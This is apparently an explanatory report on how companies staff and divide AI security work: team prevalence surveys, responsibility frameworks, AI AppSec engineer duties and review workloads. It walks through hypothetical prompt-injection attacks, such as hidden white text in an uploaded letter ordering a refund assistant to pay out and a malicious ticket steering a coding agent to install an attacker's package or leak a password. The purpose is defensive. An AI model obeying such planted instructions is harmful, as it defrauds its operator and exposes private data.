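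Steve Martano of Artico Search told Lagonsin that most data on AI risk comes from vendors, whereas this survey reflects the views of CISOs. Surveying CISOs directly is an advantage, although IANS and Artico also sell services to the security profession. The survey had only 113 respondents, so each percentage has a margin of error of several points.

### Tools and testing

AI-specific security tools and tests are uncommon, which suggests that dedicated teams are too. In Pentera's survey, only 11% of companies had security tools designed specifically for AI, while 75% relied on their existing ones. IANS found that 31% of organisations logged and monitored prompts, 19% had defences against prompt injection, 16% used AI-specific red teaming, and 15% filtered the model's output.

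IANS also found that 71% of organisations had never carried out adversarial testing of their AI systems, leaving 29% that had. If 45% of these organisations had a dedicated team, more than a third of those teams would never have run such a test. That is possible for a new team or one that mainly writes policy, but it would be surprising for a team whose main job is to protect AI systems.

This comparison is only a rough check, because the surveys covered different companies. Pentera's results on testing also contradict those from IANS. Only 4% of Pentera's respondents had added no AI-related scenarios to their red teaming or other offensive tests, and 68% said they tested for prompt injection or manipulation of a language model. Some of the disagreement comes from Pentera's broad list of scenarios. The most common, at 72%, was phishing and impersonation with AI-generated content, which tests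 a company's defences against attackers who use AI. The figure for prompt injection is harder to reconcile with IANS, and Pentera has a commercial interest in showing that testing is normal.

Some of Pentera's respondents also seem to have answered inconsistently. Asked about tools, 75% said they used existing products to protect their AI systems, and 33% said they had no technical controls for them. At least 8% must have chosen both answers. The questionnaire took about eight minutes on average, so some people may have answered quickly or understood the options differently.

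The figures on tools are another reason to be cautious about the 35% of Microsoft's respondents who planned to create a team. In mid-2024, 72% of Microsoft's respondents planned to buy a new product dedicated to AI security. About 18 months later, only 11% of Pentera's respondents had such tools, while 64% were still evaluating them. The samples differ, but the contrast suggests that many companies take a long time to carry out such plans or never do.

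### Job adverts and workforce surveys

Job adverts could provide a check that doesn't depend on executives' descriptions of their own companies, but a brief search found no count of AI security adverts from a named database. Individual adverts, such as JPMorganChase's, do not show how many other companies have a specialist unit.

Even a good count of job adverts would need careful interpretation, because one large bank might advertise ten posts and the same post might appear on several sites. The title "AI security engineer" can also refer to someone who builds AI tools for ordinary defensive work.

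The search found no survey by ISC2 or ISACA, another professional body, that counted dedicated teams. The closest workforce figure is from ISC2's 2025 study, which Pentera cites. Of 16,029 cybersecurity professionals, 41% named AI as a pressing skills need, more than named any other skill. The sample is far larger than those in the surveys of teams, but the figure measures demand for skills, not the number of dedicated teams. An employer could meet that demand by training its existing AppSec engineers, and some respondents may have meant using AI rather than securing it.

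### The likely range

Based on published figures, the share of larger companies with a dedicated AI security team could be anywhere from 10% to 45%. The upper end probably includes many committees and part-time groups. Excluding those, a reasonable estimate for 2025 and 2026 is 10% to 20%.

That estimate relies mainly on SandboxAQ's small survey. Some indirect figures fall in the same range, including the 11% of companies with AI-specific tools, the 16% that use AI red teaming and the 18% of the largest firms in IANS and Artico Search's research that had a dedicated head of AI security. None of these figures is a count of teams, and a company could have a team without any of these things, so their agreement may be partly coincidence. The share among all organisations is probably lower, because most of these surveys excluded small ones.

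A better survey of companies would include the question "How many of your employees spend more than half their working time protecting your own AI systems from attack?" It would also cover whether those people belong to a named team and whom that team reports to. Counting these employees would exclude committees whose members have other main jobs and teams that exist only as plans. The words "your own AI systems" would exclude staff who use AI to defend other systems. Researchers should report the results by company size, since a figure for banks with 50,000 employees is a poor guide to manufacturers with 1,000.

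## Which team is responsible for which part of AI security?

Most large companies probably have no dedicated AI security team, so people with other main jobs have to protect the companies' models and agents. Even a company with a specialist team needs developers who build secure products and a platform team that enforces access rules. Some published schemes divide this work among job titles, and others divide it between a company and its suppliers. Both kinds leave important decisions about a company's own teams to the company.

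### Roles in two published schemes

OpenSSF's August 2025 guide assigns two to four roles to each of its nine stages. Zhang and colleagues' January 2026 SecMLOps paper describes eight roles and the security duties of each. Both schemes are mainly for companies that train their own models. They use different names for some roles, so the table pairs the closest equivalents.

| Role | Stages in OpenSSF's guide | Main security duty in SecMLOps |
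|---|---|---|
| Business stakeholder | None | Sets security policy and oversees how staff carry it out |
| Solution architect | Planning | Designs the system and models the threats to it |
| Data engineer | Data engineering | Protects data during collection and preparation |
| Data scientist | Experimentation, pipeline development | Trains models that resist attack and protect privacy |
| Software developer | Pipeline development | Writes secure code |
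| Test engineer | Pipeline development, continuous integration | No such role |
| Infrastructure or DevOps engineer | Continuous integration, deployment | Secures the automated pipeline |
| ML or MLOps engineer | Planning, continuous integration, deployment, continuous training, serving, monitoring | Coordinates the other engineers, and runs and monitors the models |
| Security specialist | All nine, as "product security engineer" | Tests security, watches for attacks and leads incident response, as "SecMLOps engineer" |

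OpenSSF's guide has no separate AI security role. Its product security engineer works directly with developers, reviews designs and runs security assessments, but writes little code. The guide describes this engineer as experienced in security standards and code scanners, and doesn't mention knowledge of machine learning. The only person present at every stage may therefore know little about how someone could attack a model.

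The SecMLOps engineer needs experience of security testing, monitoring and incident handling in machine learning systems. Zhang and colleagues also expect security knowledge from everyone else, from the business stakeholder's basic grasp of risk to the solution architect's deep expertise in threat modelling. A company that followed this scheme would have more expertise at each stage but would have to hire or train many people. The experiments on pedestrian detection tested defences against attacks, but not whether eight kinds of staff could share the work effectively.

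The table in the SecMLOps paper also seems to contain a mistake. It lists secure data ingestion (bringing data into the system safely) as something data scientists need to know about, and adversarial machine learning as something data engineers need to know about. In the paper's text, however, data scientists specialise in adversarial machine learning and secure training, while data engineers understand attacks on incoming data. The later description of the development stage agrees with the text, because data engineers bring in and prepare the data and data scientists train and validate the model. The two table entries were almost certainly swapped, so a company that copied them into its training plan would prepare each group for the other's work.

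OpenSSF's scheme has a gap at the continuous training stage. The guide lists data poisoning among the threats there, but assigns the stage only to the product security engineer and the ML engineer. If a bank retrained its fraud model every week, the data engineer who best understood the incoming records would have no assigned role. The guide also describes a data governance analyst, who checks that the use of data follows privacy law and company policy, but doesn't assign that person to any stage.

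### Doing the work and answering for the result

A list of roles does not show what each person has to do. Many companies use a RACI chart, which distinguishes four kinds of involvement:

- **Responsible:** does the work.
- **Accountable:** answers for the result, even if somebody else did the work.
- **Consulted:** gives advice before the work or decision is final.
- **Informed:** hears about it afterwards.

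Suppose a platform engineer is responsible for installing a filter that checks what customers type into a chatbot. The chatbot's development manager might be accountable for whether the filter suits the product, and would consult a security specialist about the attacks it should stop. If the filter turned out to be useless, the manager would have to answer for it even if the engineer had installed it correctly.

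OpenSSF's table lists several roles for every stage and does not separate doing the work from being accountable for it, although OpenSSF says the table helps organisations understand who is accountable. For example, it assigns monitoring to both the ML engineer and the product security engineer. If a model suddenly becomes less accurate, the ML engineer may suspect ordinary drift and not investigate the data, while the security engineer waits for somebody to report an attack. Zhang and colleagues similarly split monitoring between an MLOps engineer, who watches the model and its infrastructure, and a SecMLOps engineer, who watches security.

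The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, tries to prevent this kind of confusion with a rule in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) that each activity should have "exactly one accountable party". Several parties may still do the work. When a company uses a cloud platform, for instance, CoSAI makes the provider responsible for identity and access management but the customer accountable for it. The provider runs the login system, and the customer answers for who has access.

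The rule works only if the accountable team also has enough authority. A security team that is responsible for a chatbot's filters but cannot change them or delay a release will take the blame for other people's decisions.

The next table applies the rule to six controls at a company that builds an agent on an outside provider's model. One internal team is accountable in each row, and the provider is responsible for its own part under its contract. The table draws on the roles in OpenSSF's guide and CoSAI's framework, but neither divides duties among these internal teams this way, and a company could reasonably choose differently.

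| Control | Platform team | Developer team | Security team | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Stores the records and prevents later changes | Accountable: records where each dataset and document came from | Sets the minimum record and checks samples | Documents its own training data |
| Model approval | Blocks models and versions that lack approval | Tests whether the model suits the product | Accountable: approves or rejects each version on security grounds | Publishes test results and announces changes |
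| Agent identity and permissions | Gives each agent its own identity and enforces its permissions | Accountable: requests only the access the product needs | Sets upper limits and reviews them regularly | Takes part only if it hosts the agent |
| Input and output checks | Supplies shared filters | Accountable: builds checks that suit the product | Attacks the checks to find weaknesses | Trains the model to resist attacks and documents known weaknesses |
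| Logging | Accountable: collects and protects the logs | Makes the product record what it reads and does | Decides what to record and looks for attacks | Supplies logs from its own service |
| Incident response | Switches off access or restores an earlier version | Repairs the product | Accountable: leads the response | Investigates its model and tells customers what it finds |

Developers are accountable for an agent's permissions because they know what the product needs. The platform team enforces those permissions so that a developer under deadline pressure cannot widen them alone. Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent without its own managed identity and minimal access rights may read or change sensitive data that nobody meant it to reach.

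Logging has to cover more than the conversation, or investigators might know what a customer typed but not which payment followed. For agents, CoSAI recommends recording which agent acted, which tools it called and with what instructions, what it exchanged with other agents, when a person overrode it, and any attempt to exceed its limits.

A company with a dedicated AI security team could give it all the duties in the security column. Otherwise, AppSec staff could test the checks, the identity team could review permissions, and the existing incident response team could lead during an attack. Someone would have to make sure that these groups together covered the whole column.

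### A hypothetical refund assistant

Consider an imaginary bank whose support assistant reads documents that customers upload and can issue refunds of up to $200 without a person's approval. The bank's developers built it on a model that they reach through a managed cloud platform. A fraudster uploads a letter complaining about an account charge that never existed. White text on the letter's white background tells the assistant to approve a $200 refund. If each team does its job, the attack should go as follows:

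1. The developers' software extracts the text, marks it as untrusted and looks for hidden passages. The provider's model and filters may also recognise the instruction. All these checks can fail, especially if the fraudster keeps changing the wording.
2. Suppose they do fail, and the model asks the refund service for $200. The refund service is ordinary code that the developers wrote. It looks for a matching charge on the account, finds none and refuses.
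3. The platform team's access rules confine the assistant to the account of the customer in the conversation. They also prevent it from raising its own limit, even if the hidden text tells it to.
4. The platform team's logs record the letter, the model's request and the refusal. When similar requests keep arriving, the security team's monitoring raises an alert.
5. The security team leads the response. The platform team switches off refunds but leaves the assistant able to answer questions. The developers improve their checks, and the bank sends the hidden text to the model provider.

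The check for a matching charge limits the damage most, because it works even if the model fully follows the hidden instruction.

CoSAI divides responsibility for a similar case in much the same way. In its example, prompt injection makes a customer-facing chatbot reveal personal information from a database. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider has to keep its customers' systems isolated from each other. The application developer has to validate the input and restrict the chatbot's access to the data. The organisation that deploys the chatbot has to classify the data, decide what the chatbot can see and prepare for incidents.

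Now suppose that each group at the imaginary bank assumes another group has the important control:

- The developers trust the provider's filter to catch hidden instructions. They also think the $200 limit will contain any damage, so they don't check for a matching charge.
- The platform team applies the limit to each request, as the developers asked. It assumes that the developers count how many refunds each customer receives.
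- The security team has reviewed who can reach the assistant, and assumes that the fraud department watches refunds.
- The fraud department watches card payments and treats refunds as an ordinary cost of customer support.
- The provider has warned customers that the model may follow instructions in documents, but nobody at the bank has the job of reading such warnings.

The limit applies to each refund, not to the total. If the fraudster controls 40 accounts and makes 25 successful requests from each, the bank loses 40 × 25 × $200, or $200,000. If all the requests came on the same day, a daily limit of $200 per customer would keep the loss to $8,000. The check for a matching charge would stop all of these payments.

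The bank may also respond slowly once it notices. If the developers never built a way to disable refunds alone, staff might hesitate to turn off the whole assistant while thousands of honest customers are using it. The security team might not know who can authorise the shutdown.

CoSAI says people must be able to intervene immediately in any autonomous agent. Developers build the controls for this, and the organisation decides who may use them and trains those people. In its example, senior AI operations staff can pause an agent after a policy breach, an incident commander can halt it after a safety violation, and the CISO or another executive can order an emergency shutdown. For agents that act with little supervision, CoSAI asks for tests of the off switch every month or after each deployment.

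The bank could have found the false assumptions before release by holding a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imaginary attack. CoSAI includes such exercises in its implementation plan. The bank would only have needed to ask each team which control would stop the second false refund, and who had built it.

### Duties of the provider and the customer

Many of the bank's duties would move to the supplier if it bought a finished assistant, while training its own model would add duties that the model provider now has. Cloud companies have long published "shared responsibility" models that divide security duties between themselves and their customers, and some of these now cover AI.

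Microsoft's version has three layers. The AI platform is the model and the infrastructure that runs it. The AI application is the product people use, including its connections to data and other software. AI usage is how people use the product and what data they give it. In general, whoever performs a task is responsible for securing it. Microsoft also has a companion version for autonomous agents.

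CoSAI divides responsibility for AI security into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Separating the platform from the model provider helps, for example, when a bank uses one developer's model through another company's cloud service. If the bank has contracts with both, it can see which supplier should isolate its data and which should document the model's weaknesses.

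The following table combines the two schemes. CoSAI treats adapting a model as something a customer can do on a managed platform, but the table shows it separately because it adds significant duties.

| What the company uses | Provider's main duties | Company's main duties |
|---|---|---|
| A finished AI application | The model, the platform, the application's design and its built-in safeguards | Deciding who may use it and what data it can reach, choosing settings, training users |
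| A purchased model in its own application | The model, the computing infrastructure and basic filters | The duties above, plus choosing and testing the model, and securing the application and its tools |
| A model that it has adapted | The original model and, on a managed platform, the infrastructure | The duties above, plus the data used for adaptation and tests of the changed model |
| A model that it has trained itself | Computing infrastructure, if the company rents it | Everything else, including training data, filters and monitoring |

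Microsoft advises companies to start with finished applications and move to a managed platform only if those do not meet their needs. It recommends building custom models only to organisations with deep expertise. The advice makes sense for a company with few specialists, because each step down the table adds skilled work. Microsoft also sells the finished applications and the platform. CoSAI lists disadvantages of buying a finished product, including limited knowledge of the model's behaviour and training data, and dependence on the provider's safety systems.

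The schemes differ on who is responsible for adapted models. CoSAI makes the application developer responsible for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) but makes the model provider accountable for it. Holding the provider accountable is reasonable when the flaw is in its tuning service, but less so when the bank uploads poisoned examples that the provider cannot recognise. Under Microsoft's general rule, the bank would be responsible for any tuning it did itself. It is safer for the bank to treat the adapted model as its own and test it again.

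A company can also download a published model, such as one from the Llama or Mistral families, and run it on rented computers. It then has to supply all the filters and monitoring, but it controls when the model changes, so a provider cannot silently replace the version the security team approved.

According to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, a customer always remains accountable for its data, its user identities, the security of its devices and the way it uses the technology. In *AI security and Zero Trust*, Microsoft expects the customer to secure any data that the customer provides or the service generates, even with a finished product such as Copilot.

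The same Microsoft training page makes the customer responsible for handling prompt injection through input validation, access controls and monitoring. CoSAI assigns some of that responsibility to the model provider too, which could matter if the bank wanted its provider to help pay for the false refunds. However, CoSAI says its framework does not determine the consequences of a failure, and tells companies to settle those in their contracts.

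A contract with a supplier may not protect the bank from its own customers' claims. CoSAI cites a Canadian case in which an airline's chatbot gave a customer information that contradicted the airline's bereavement policy. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, but the airline still had to pay the customer $812.02.

When CoSAI (2026) announced its framework, it described how, after a failure, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the model. The framework should reduce such disputes, but CoSAI does not always apply its own rule of one accountable party. When a company builds on a managed platform, the framework marks accountability for retrieved documents as "shared". If the same applied to a letter uploaded to the bank's assistant, it would be unclear who was accountable for the document that contained the hidden instruction.

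Agents create a similar problem. CoSAI's detailed table makes the application developer accountable for every part of the application, but for highly autonomous agents, the developer shares accountability with the "agentic provider", the company that supplies the software that runs the agents. The bank's assistant might count as highly autonomous because it issues small refunds without approval. If so, the bank's contract would need to specify which company checks a refund request before the payment goes through.

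Most of these divisions also treat the customer as a single party, although the customer's developers, platform staff and security staff may each expect another to act. CoSAI goes a little further in its template for a governance committee, which gives each layer an internal leader:

- compliance or legal staff for business and usage
- operations or security staff for information
- developers for the application
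- platform or infrastructure staff for the platform
- vendor managers for the model provider

At the imaginary bank, this arrangement would at least make the vendor manager responsible for reading the provider's warning about documents. The vendor manager might not understand what the warning meant for the refund service, so the developers would still need to see it.

### Who deploys AI and who pays to protect it

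The group that decides to launch an AI product is often not the group that has to protect it. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Google, security teams led AI protection in just over half of organisations. According to Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence*, the same survey found that dedicated AI teams, IT departments and cross-functional groups took part in deployment decisions. CISOs often oversaw AI security budgets alongside technology and business leaders. The article gives no percentages for deployment or budgets, so it does not show how often one group decided alone.

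Security Boulevard's *CSA Study* (2025) also describes AI ownership as diffuse. At the imaginary bank, the customer support division might ask for automatic refunds to save staff time. An AI team would build the assistant, and the security team would have to protect it. If the chief information officer controlled the logging budget, the security team might have to ask another department for money to monitor a product it had not chosen.

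Security staff can still be involved early despite the separation. Help Net Security reports that security teams were contributing earlier to the design and testing of AI systems, partly because they had started using AI in their own work. This could help them notice a risky feature before release, but they would still need the authority to have it changed.

A security team that leads AI protection may still not cover every kind of attack. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025), 52% of respondents named data exposure as their top security concern, while 12% named damage to a model's integrity and 10% named data poisoning. The Alliance concluded that many organisations were treating AI security as an extension of existing privacy and governance work. The report also lists skills gaps and limited understanding of AI-specific risks as obstacles.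 A security team with these priorities might restrict which customer records the bank's assistant can read, but leave the developers to deal with the hidden instruction.

In Proofpoint's survey, the people who deploy AI more often seem to be responsible for protecting it too. Proofpoint's *Confronting hard truths about enterprise AI security* (2025) ranks chief information officers first among those in charge of AI security, and also lists chief data officers (17% of organisations) and infrastructure teams (15%). Business Wire notes that this differs from other areas of security, where the CISO usually has primary responsibility.

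An executive who both deploys and protects AI can pay for a control without asking another department, and has fewer handovers to manage. But the same executive may be tempted to accept a weak control in order to launch quickly. Proofpoint, which sells security software, adds that departments may each take their own approach to governance. A bank could then have one set of rules for agents under its chief data officer and another for agents under its infrastructure team.

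Whether a control gets built can also depend on whose budget covers the losses it would prevent. If the support division receives the savings from automatic refunds while another department bears the losses from false refunds, the division's managers have little reason to delay the launch to add a check that each refund matches a charge. They have a much stronger reason to pay for that check if the losses come out of their own budget.

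## What does an AI application security engineer do?

The bank in the last example needed someone to notice, before release, that its refund assistant didn't check for a matching charge. In a company that builds its own software, finding such flaws is usually an application security engineer's job. Large employers now advertise AI versions of this job, but adverts with nearly the same title can describe quite different work.

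### Three jobs with similar titles

**Securing products that contain AI** is AI AppSec in the strict sense. Amazon's *AI Security Engineer, AppSec AI*, for example, writes threat models for many software projects, reviews code by hand and with tools, trains developers and advises them on design. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Agent Security* has a narrower job, building the identity, network and sandbox controls that limit what agents can reach. Microsoft's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) does similar work on its Copilot assistant, and Capital One's *Senior Manager, Information Security Office (ISO) Consultant* (2026) is a security specialist who supports the bank's AI division.

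The job can include securing code that AI has written, even if the finished product contains no model. For example, someone has to catch the flaws in a payroll program that a developer wrote with a coding agent. *Senior Application Security Engineer, AI*, an advert with no named employer, lists guardrails for coding agents alongside older application security duties, such as managing passwords in the delivery pipeline and sorting through scanner results. A brief search found no other advert for this kind of work.

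Some AI security jobs involve applying AI to security work. The engineer in JPMorganChase's *Senior Lead Security Engineer, AI* would mainly build AI tools for security staff, such as an assistant that sorts alerts, although the title suggests a job protecting the bank's models. 100Hires' *Application Security AI Engineer* describes a job using advanced models to find flaws in code and suggest fixes, with people reviewing the results. Microsoft's *Senior AI Software Engineer* (2026) describes a job building AI-based security products for customers.

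The three jobs overlap. The JPMorganChase engineer would also test the new tools with hostile prompts, because an assistant that reads attackers' messages needs protection too. Some job titles could fit any of the three. Walmart's *(USA) Staff, Application Security Engineer* (2026), for example, has an "AI Focus" and calls for experience in both AppSec and machine learning.

The table shows eight adverts from six large employers.

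| Employer | Title | Date | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | AI Security Engineer, AppSec AI | January 2025 or earlier | Securing AI products |
| Microsoft | Senior AI Software Engineer | January 2026 | Using AI for security |
| Capital One | Senior Manager, Information Security Office Consultant | April 2026 | Securing AI products |
| Microsoft | Member of Technical Staff, Security Engineer | April 2026 | Securing AI products |
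| Walmart | Staff, Application Security Engineer, AI Focus | April 2026 | Unclear |
| JPMorganChase | Full Stack Lead Security Engineer | 2026 | Securing AI products |
| JPMorganChase | Senior Lead Security Engineer, AI | 2026 | Using AI for security |
| OpenAI | Security Engineer, Agent Security | Undated | Securing AI products |

Five of the eight are for securing AI products, but they came from a search for AI security titles, so they do not show the mix in the wider market. For *What 5,197 Job Postings Reveal About AppSec Hiring* (2026), Pixee, which sells tools for fixing software flaws, used a language model to classify 132 AppSec adverts that mentioned AI. About 46% treated AI as a tool for security work, 27% described a dedicated AI security role, and 18% treated AI mainly as a source of threats. The rest did not specify what the engineer would do with AI. Pixee's set included ordinary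 AppSec jobs in which AI was a minor requirement, which probably explains much of the difference between the two sets.

Pixee also found that "agentic" security jobs could involve securing agents in products, controlling the agents that staff use, or using agents to do application security work.

### Skills

Most of the skills in these adverts are familiar from conventional security engineering. Amazon asks for programming ability, knowledge of network protocols and at least three years of security engineering. It also requires knowledge of generative AI systems and how to attack and fix them. OpenAI wants deep expertise in isolating software, but lists familiarity with AI security as "nice-to-have". JPMorganChase requires Python, cloud AI services and the basics of AI red teaming, and prefers expertise in running AI red team exercises. ResumeGeni's *Lead AI AppSec Engineer* (2026) is an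 unnamed investment firm's advert for an experienced AppSec engineer who will apply "those fundamentals" to AI.

These employers seem to prefer a security engineer who has learned about models to a machine learning researcher who has learned about security. Snyk's *The Rise of the AI Security Engineer* (2026) proposes a broader role. Its ideal candidate has at least five years' experience, knows machine learning frameworks, can discuss mathematical attacks with researchers and can explain the risks to the board. The duties include threat modelling, scanning model files and watching for unusual behaviour.

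Snyk sells a platform and runs a certification programme for AI security engineers, so it has a commercial interest in promoting the role. Its definition is a useful list of possible duties but weak evidence of what employers need. For the same reason, its October 2025 prediction that every Fortune 500 company would employ such engineers within three years is weak evidence of future demand.

### A design review from inventory to monitoring

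A software company might want an internal agent to help fix bugs. The agent would read a customer's support ticket, find the relevant code, write a correction and open a pull request, which is a proposed change that a colleague normally reviews before it joins the main code. The agent would use a model from an outside provider. An AI AppSec engineer might review the design as follows.

Taking inventory of what an AI agent uses is mostly ordinary AppSec work. The engineer lists the ticket system, code repositories, third-party packages and every password or key the agent uses. The list also has to include the model's version, the agent's instruction files, its stored memory and the tools it can call. Without these additional entries, the company may struggle to find out later why the agent's behaviour changed.

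The engineer maps where data enters and leaves the system, which is ordinary AppSec work. Only staff can start the agent, but any customer can write a ticket, so text from outside reaches a system that can also read private code. Opening a pull request triggers the company's automated tests, which run the proposed code before anybody has read it. An AppSec engineer would recognise that danger without any AI training, because a malicious human contributor could exploit it the same way.

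**Threat modelling** requires knowledge of models, because the engineer has to recognise that a ticket could contain a prompt injection. For example, an attacker could report a login fault, paste in a long error log, and write in one line of it that the correct fix is to install a package the attacker controls. Another ticket might get the agent to copy a password from the code into a web address and then visit that address.

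Exam objectives from CompTIA (2025), which certifies IT staff, list several references for this step, including MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and top-ten lists of risks from OWASP, a software security organisation. The engineer can take known attacks from these sources but has to work out which ones matter for an agent that reads tickets and writes code.

Setting the agent's permissions is ordinary AppSec work. The agent gets its own identity and can read only the repositories it needs. It can propose changes but not merge them into the main code, and it cannot edit the delivery pipeline or its own instruction files. Automated tests run in a sandbox with no production passwords and no internet access except to a store of approved packages. These limits still work if the model follows the attacker's instructions, as does the bank's check for a matching charge.

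The package rule blocks some genuine fixes that need a new package. The engineer might let the agent request one from a person, which keeps the agent useful but gives an attacker another chance to deceive somebody.

**Tests (both kinds of knowledge).** When the engineer tries to merge a change with the agent's credentials, the attempt should fail every time. Testing how the model responds to malicious tickets requires many attempts and wordings. Microsoft's job advertisement *Software Engineer* describes building automated tests of this kind for Copilot, covering prompt injection, jailbreaks and the misuse of connected tools.

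**Release decision (both).** If the agent can merge its own changes, the engineer should recommend delaying the release until developers fix the fault. A decision about a small chance that the model obeys a malicious ticket requires more judgement, because the available fixes may not remove that risk entirely. The engineer must estimate what an attacker could still do within the agent's permissions. One option is to release the agent first for a few repositories where a bad change would do little harm.

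**Monitoring (both).** The company records each ticket, the tools the agent called and the resulting change. An alert when the agent tries to reach a forbidden file is ordinary security monitoring. Knowledge of models matters more in deciding when to repeat the attack tests, such as after the provider updates the model or a developer rewrites the instructions. CompTIA also includes monitoring AI costs, which could reveal an attacker who sends very long tickets to run up the company's bill.

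An ordinary AppSec engineer could therefore do much of this review, including the permissions step, which probably prevents the most damage. The main risk is a mistaken threat model. An engineer who assumed tickets were harmless text might approve wider permissions and never test the agent against a malicious ticket.

### Why the tests report a failure rate

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same ticket can produce a safe change on one run and a dangerous one on the next. A single successful test is therefore very weak evidence that the system is safe.

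If the engineer runs one malicious ticket 200 times and the agent proposes the attacker's package six times, the measured failure rate is 3%. If that were the true rate, a single test would miss the problem 97% of the time. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%. If developers then changed the agent's instructions and the next 200 runs produced two failures, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

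Even a test with no failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the engineer needs 0.99ⁿ to be less than 0.05, which takes 299 runs without a failure.

The result applies only to the ticket, model version and settings tested. An average over several tickets can also mislead. If one of ten malicious tickets works 30% of the time and the others never work, the average is 3%, but an attacker who finds the successful wording can keep using it. The engineer should report the worst result as well as the average.

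The engineer also needs to decide what counts as a failure. Proposing a malicious package is less serious than getting it into the main code. If a separate package filter blocks nine out of ten such proposals, the 3% rate falls to 0.3% before a colleague reviews the change. This assumes that the filter works equally well on the packages an attacker chooses, which the engineer would also have to test.

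### The staffing ratio and where it came from

A common rule of thumb is one AppSec engineer per 100 developers. It appears to come from BSIMM (Building Security In Maturity Model), a study of companies' software security programmes that began in 2008. *Positive impact of an SSG* (Migues, 2009), a mailing list message by a BSIMM co-author, is the earliest source that a brief search found. It gives an average of a little under 100 developers and testers for each member of the software security group, based on specific large organisations. Migues expected the average to change as BSIMM added smaller ones.

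The ratio was an observation, not a recommendation. InformIT stresses that BSIMM describes what companies do and does not tell them what they should do. Later editions also gave higher staffing levels:

- The third edition, with 42 companies, had two full-time specialists per 100 developers, according to Global Security Mag's *BSIMM3 Release Doubles Software Security Measurement Data and Includes Measurements Over Time*.
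- The fifth had 1.4 per 100, as ADTmag's *BSIMM-V* (2013) reported.
- The tenth had one security group member for every 73 developers, or about 1.4 per 100, according to Security Boulevard's *BSIMM10 by the numbers* (2019).

These companies had organised security programmes, so an average company may have fewer specialists. Many also had security champions to help. TechBeacon's *BSIMM12 is here* reports more than 3,000 security group members and another 6,000 champions in the 2021 study. A company that hires one engineer per 100 developers but has no champions is therefore not copying what the participants did.

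### How AI-written code affects the workload

AI coding tools can add to an AppSec engineer's work even if the company builds no AI products. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

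Suppose another company has 100 developers and one AppSec engineer. The developers open 400 pull requests a month, and a tenth of those, or 40, need a security review. If each review takes two hours, the engineer spends 80 hours a month on reviews. If the number of pull requests rose to 2.09 times that level, or 836, about 84 would need a review, which would take 167 hours. That is roughly a full-time job, and it would leave no time for threat models or training.

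This example assumes that the number of developers, the share of changes needing review and the time per review all stay the same. It also assumes that the second company would see the same increase as the first. Each of these could be wrong:

- **The increase may be smaller.** The company in the study put no limit on spending for its AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper bound than an average. Their main estimate, which removes changes affecting the whole company, is an increase of 1.46 times. That would mean about 58 reviews.
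- **The starting number may be higher.** At the studied company's original rate, 100 developers would open 2,120 pull requests a month, not 400. If a tenth needed review, the load would rise from 212 to 443, far too many for one engineer. To start with 40 reviews, the company could send fewer than 2% of changes to security.
- **The share needing review may change.** Security staff often review new features more closely than routine maintenance. He and colleagues estimate that heavier AI use roughly doubled the number of feature changes per developer, so the extra work was not mostly routine.
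- **Each review may take longer.** The median pull request in the study grew from 35 changed lines to 61. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. If time rose in proportion, 84 reviews would take as long as about 93 did before.

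Automated review could reduce the engineer's load, but only if it settles some cases without a full human review. In the example, it would have to settle about 52% of the 84 reviews to bring the load back to 40. If the engineer spent 15 minutes checking each automated result, it would have to settle about 60%. Automation could also add work. If it flagged 5% of the other 752 pull requests for the engineer's attention, the total would rise to about 121 reviews.

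At the company in the study, the share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The human reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without any comment stayed at about half.

He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed. This is some reassurance about quality, but a security flaw can go unnoticed until somebody exploits it. They also did not measure security reviews separately, so the company's security specialists may have been more careful than its other reviewers.

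*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in a larger set of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines, whether or not the changes showed signs of AI use. Reviewers may have been paying less attention, although a reviewer can read code carefully and have nothing to add. For the support-ticket agent, it would be risky to rely on a colleague's approval as the main defence against a malicious change.

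Automated security tools may help most with newer code, where AI has also increased output most. Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* argues that tools that find and fix flaws automatically can relieve staff shortages for new code that AI writes and maintains, but not for older systems. In He and colleagues' study, AI adoption raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, where the increase could have been due to chance. An AppSec engineer might therefore let automated tools handle more of the new code and spend the time saved on older systems, provided the company has tested what the tools miss.

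### Certificates and the NICE Framework

The job of AI application security engineer has no standard official definition. The closest US government document is NIST's NICE Framework, a shared catalogue for describing cybersecurity work. It distinguishes work roles, which group the tasks people do, from competency areas, which group what people need to know. AI Security is a competency area, so an ordinary AppSec engineer could acquire it without changing jobs.

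Prebil's (2024) plan for the NICE Framework separated the security of AI systems from the use of AI across cybersecurity work. The framework's description of AI security has since shifted towards using AI. The earlier description, reproduced by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covered protecting AI against cyberattacks, containing it and reducing the threat from malicious AI or its users. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) instead describes the ability to understand AI systems and use them securely, which could apply to many more employees.

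The December 2025 version lists 70 knowledge items and 20 skills for the area. NIST wrote 31 of the knowledge items and seven of the skills for that release, so more than half of each list came from existing cybersecurity work.

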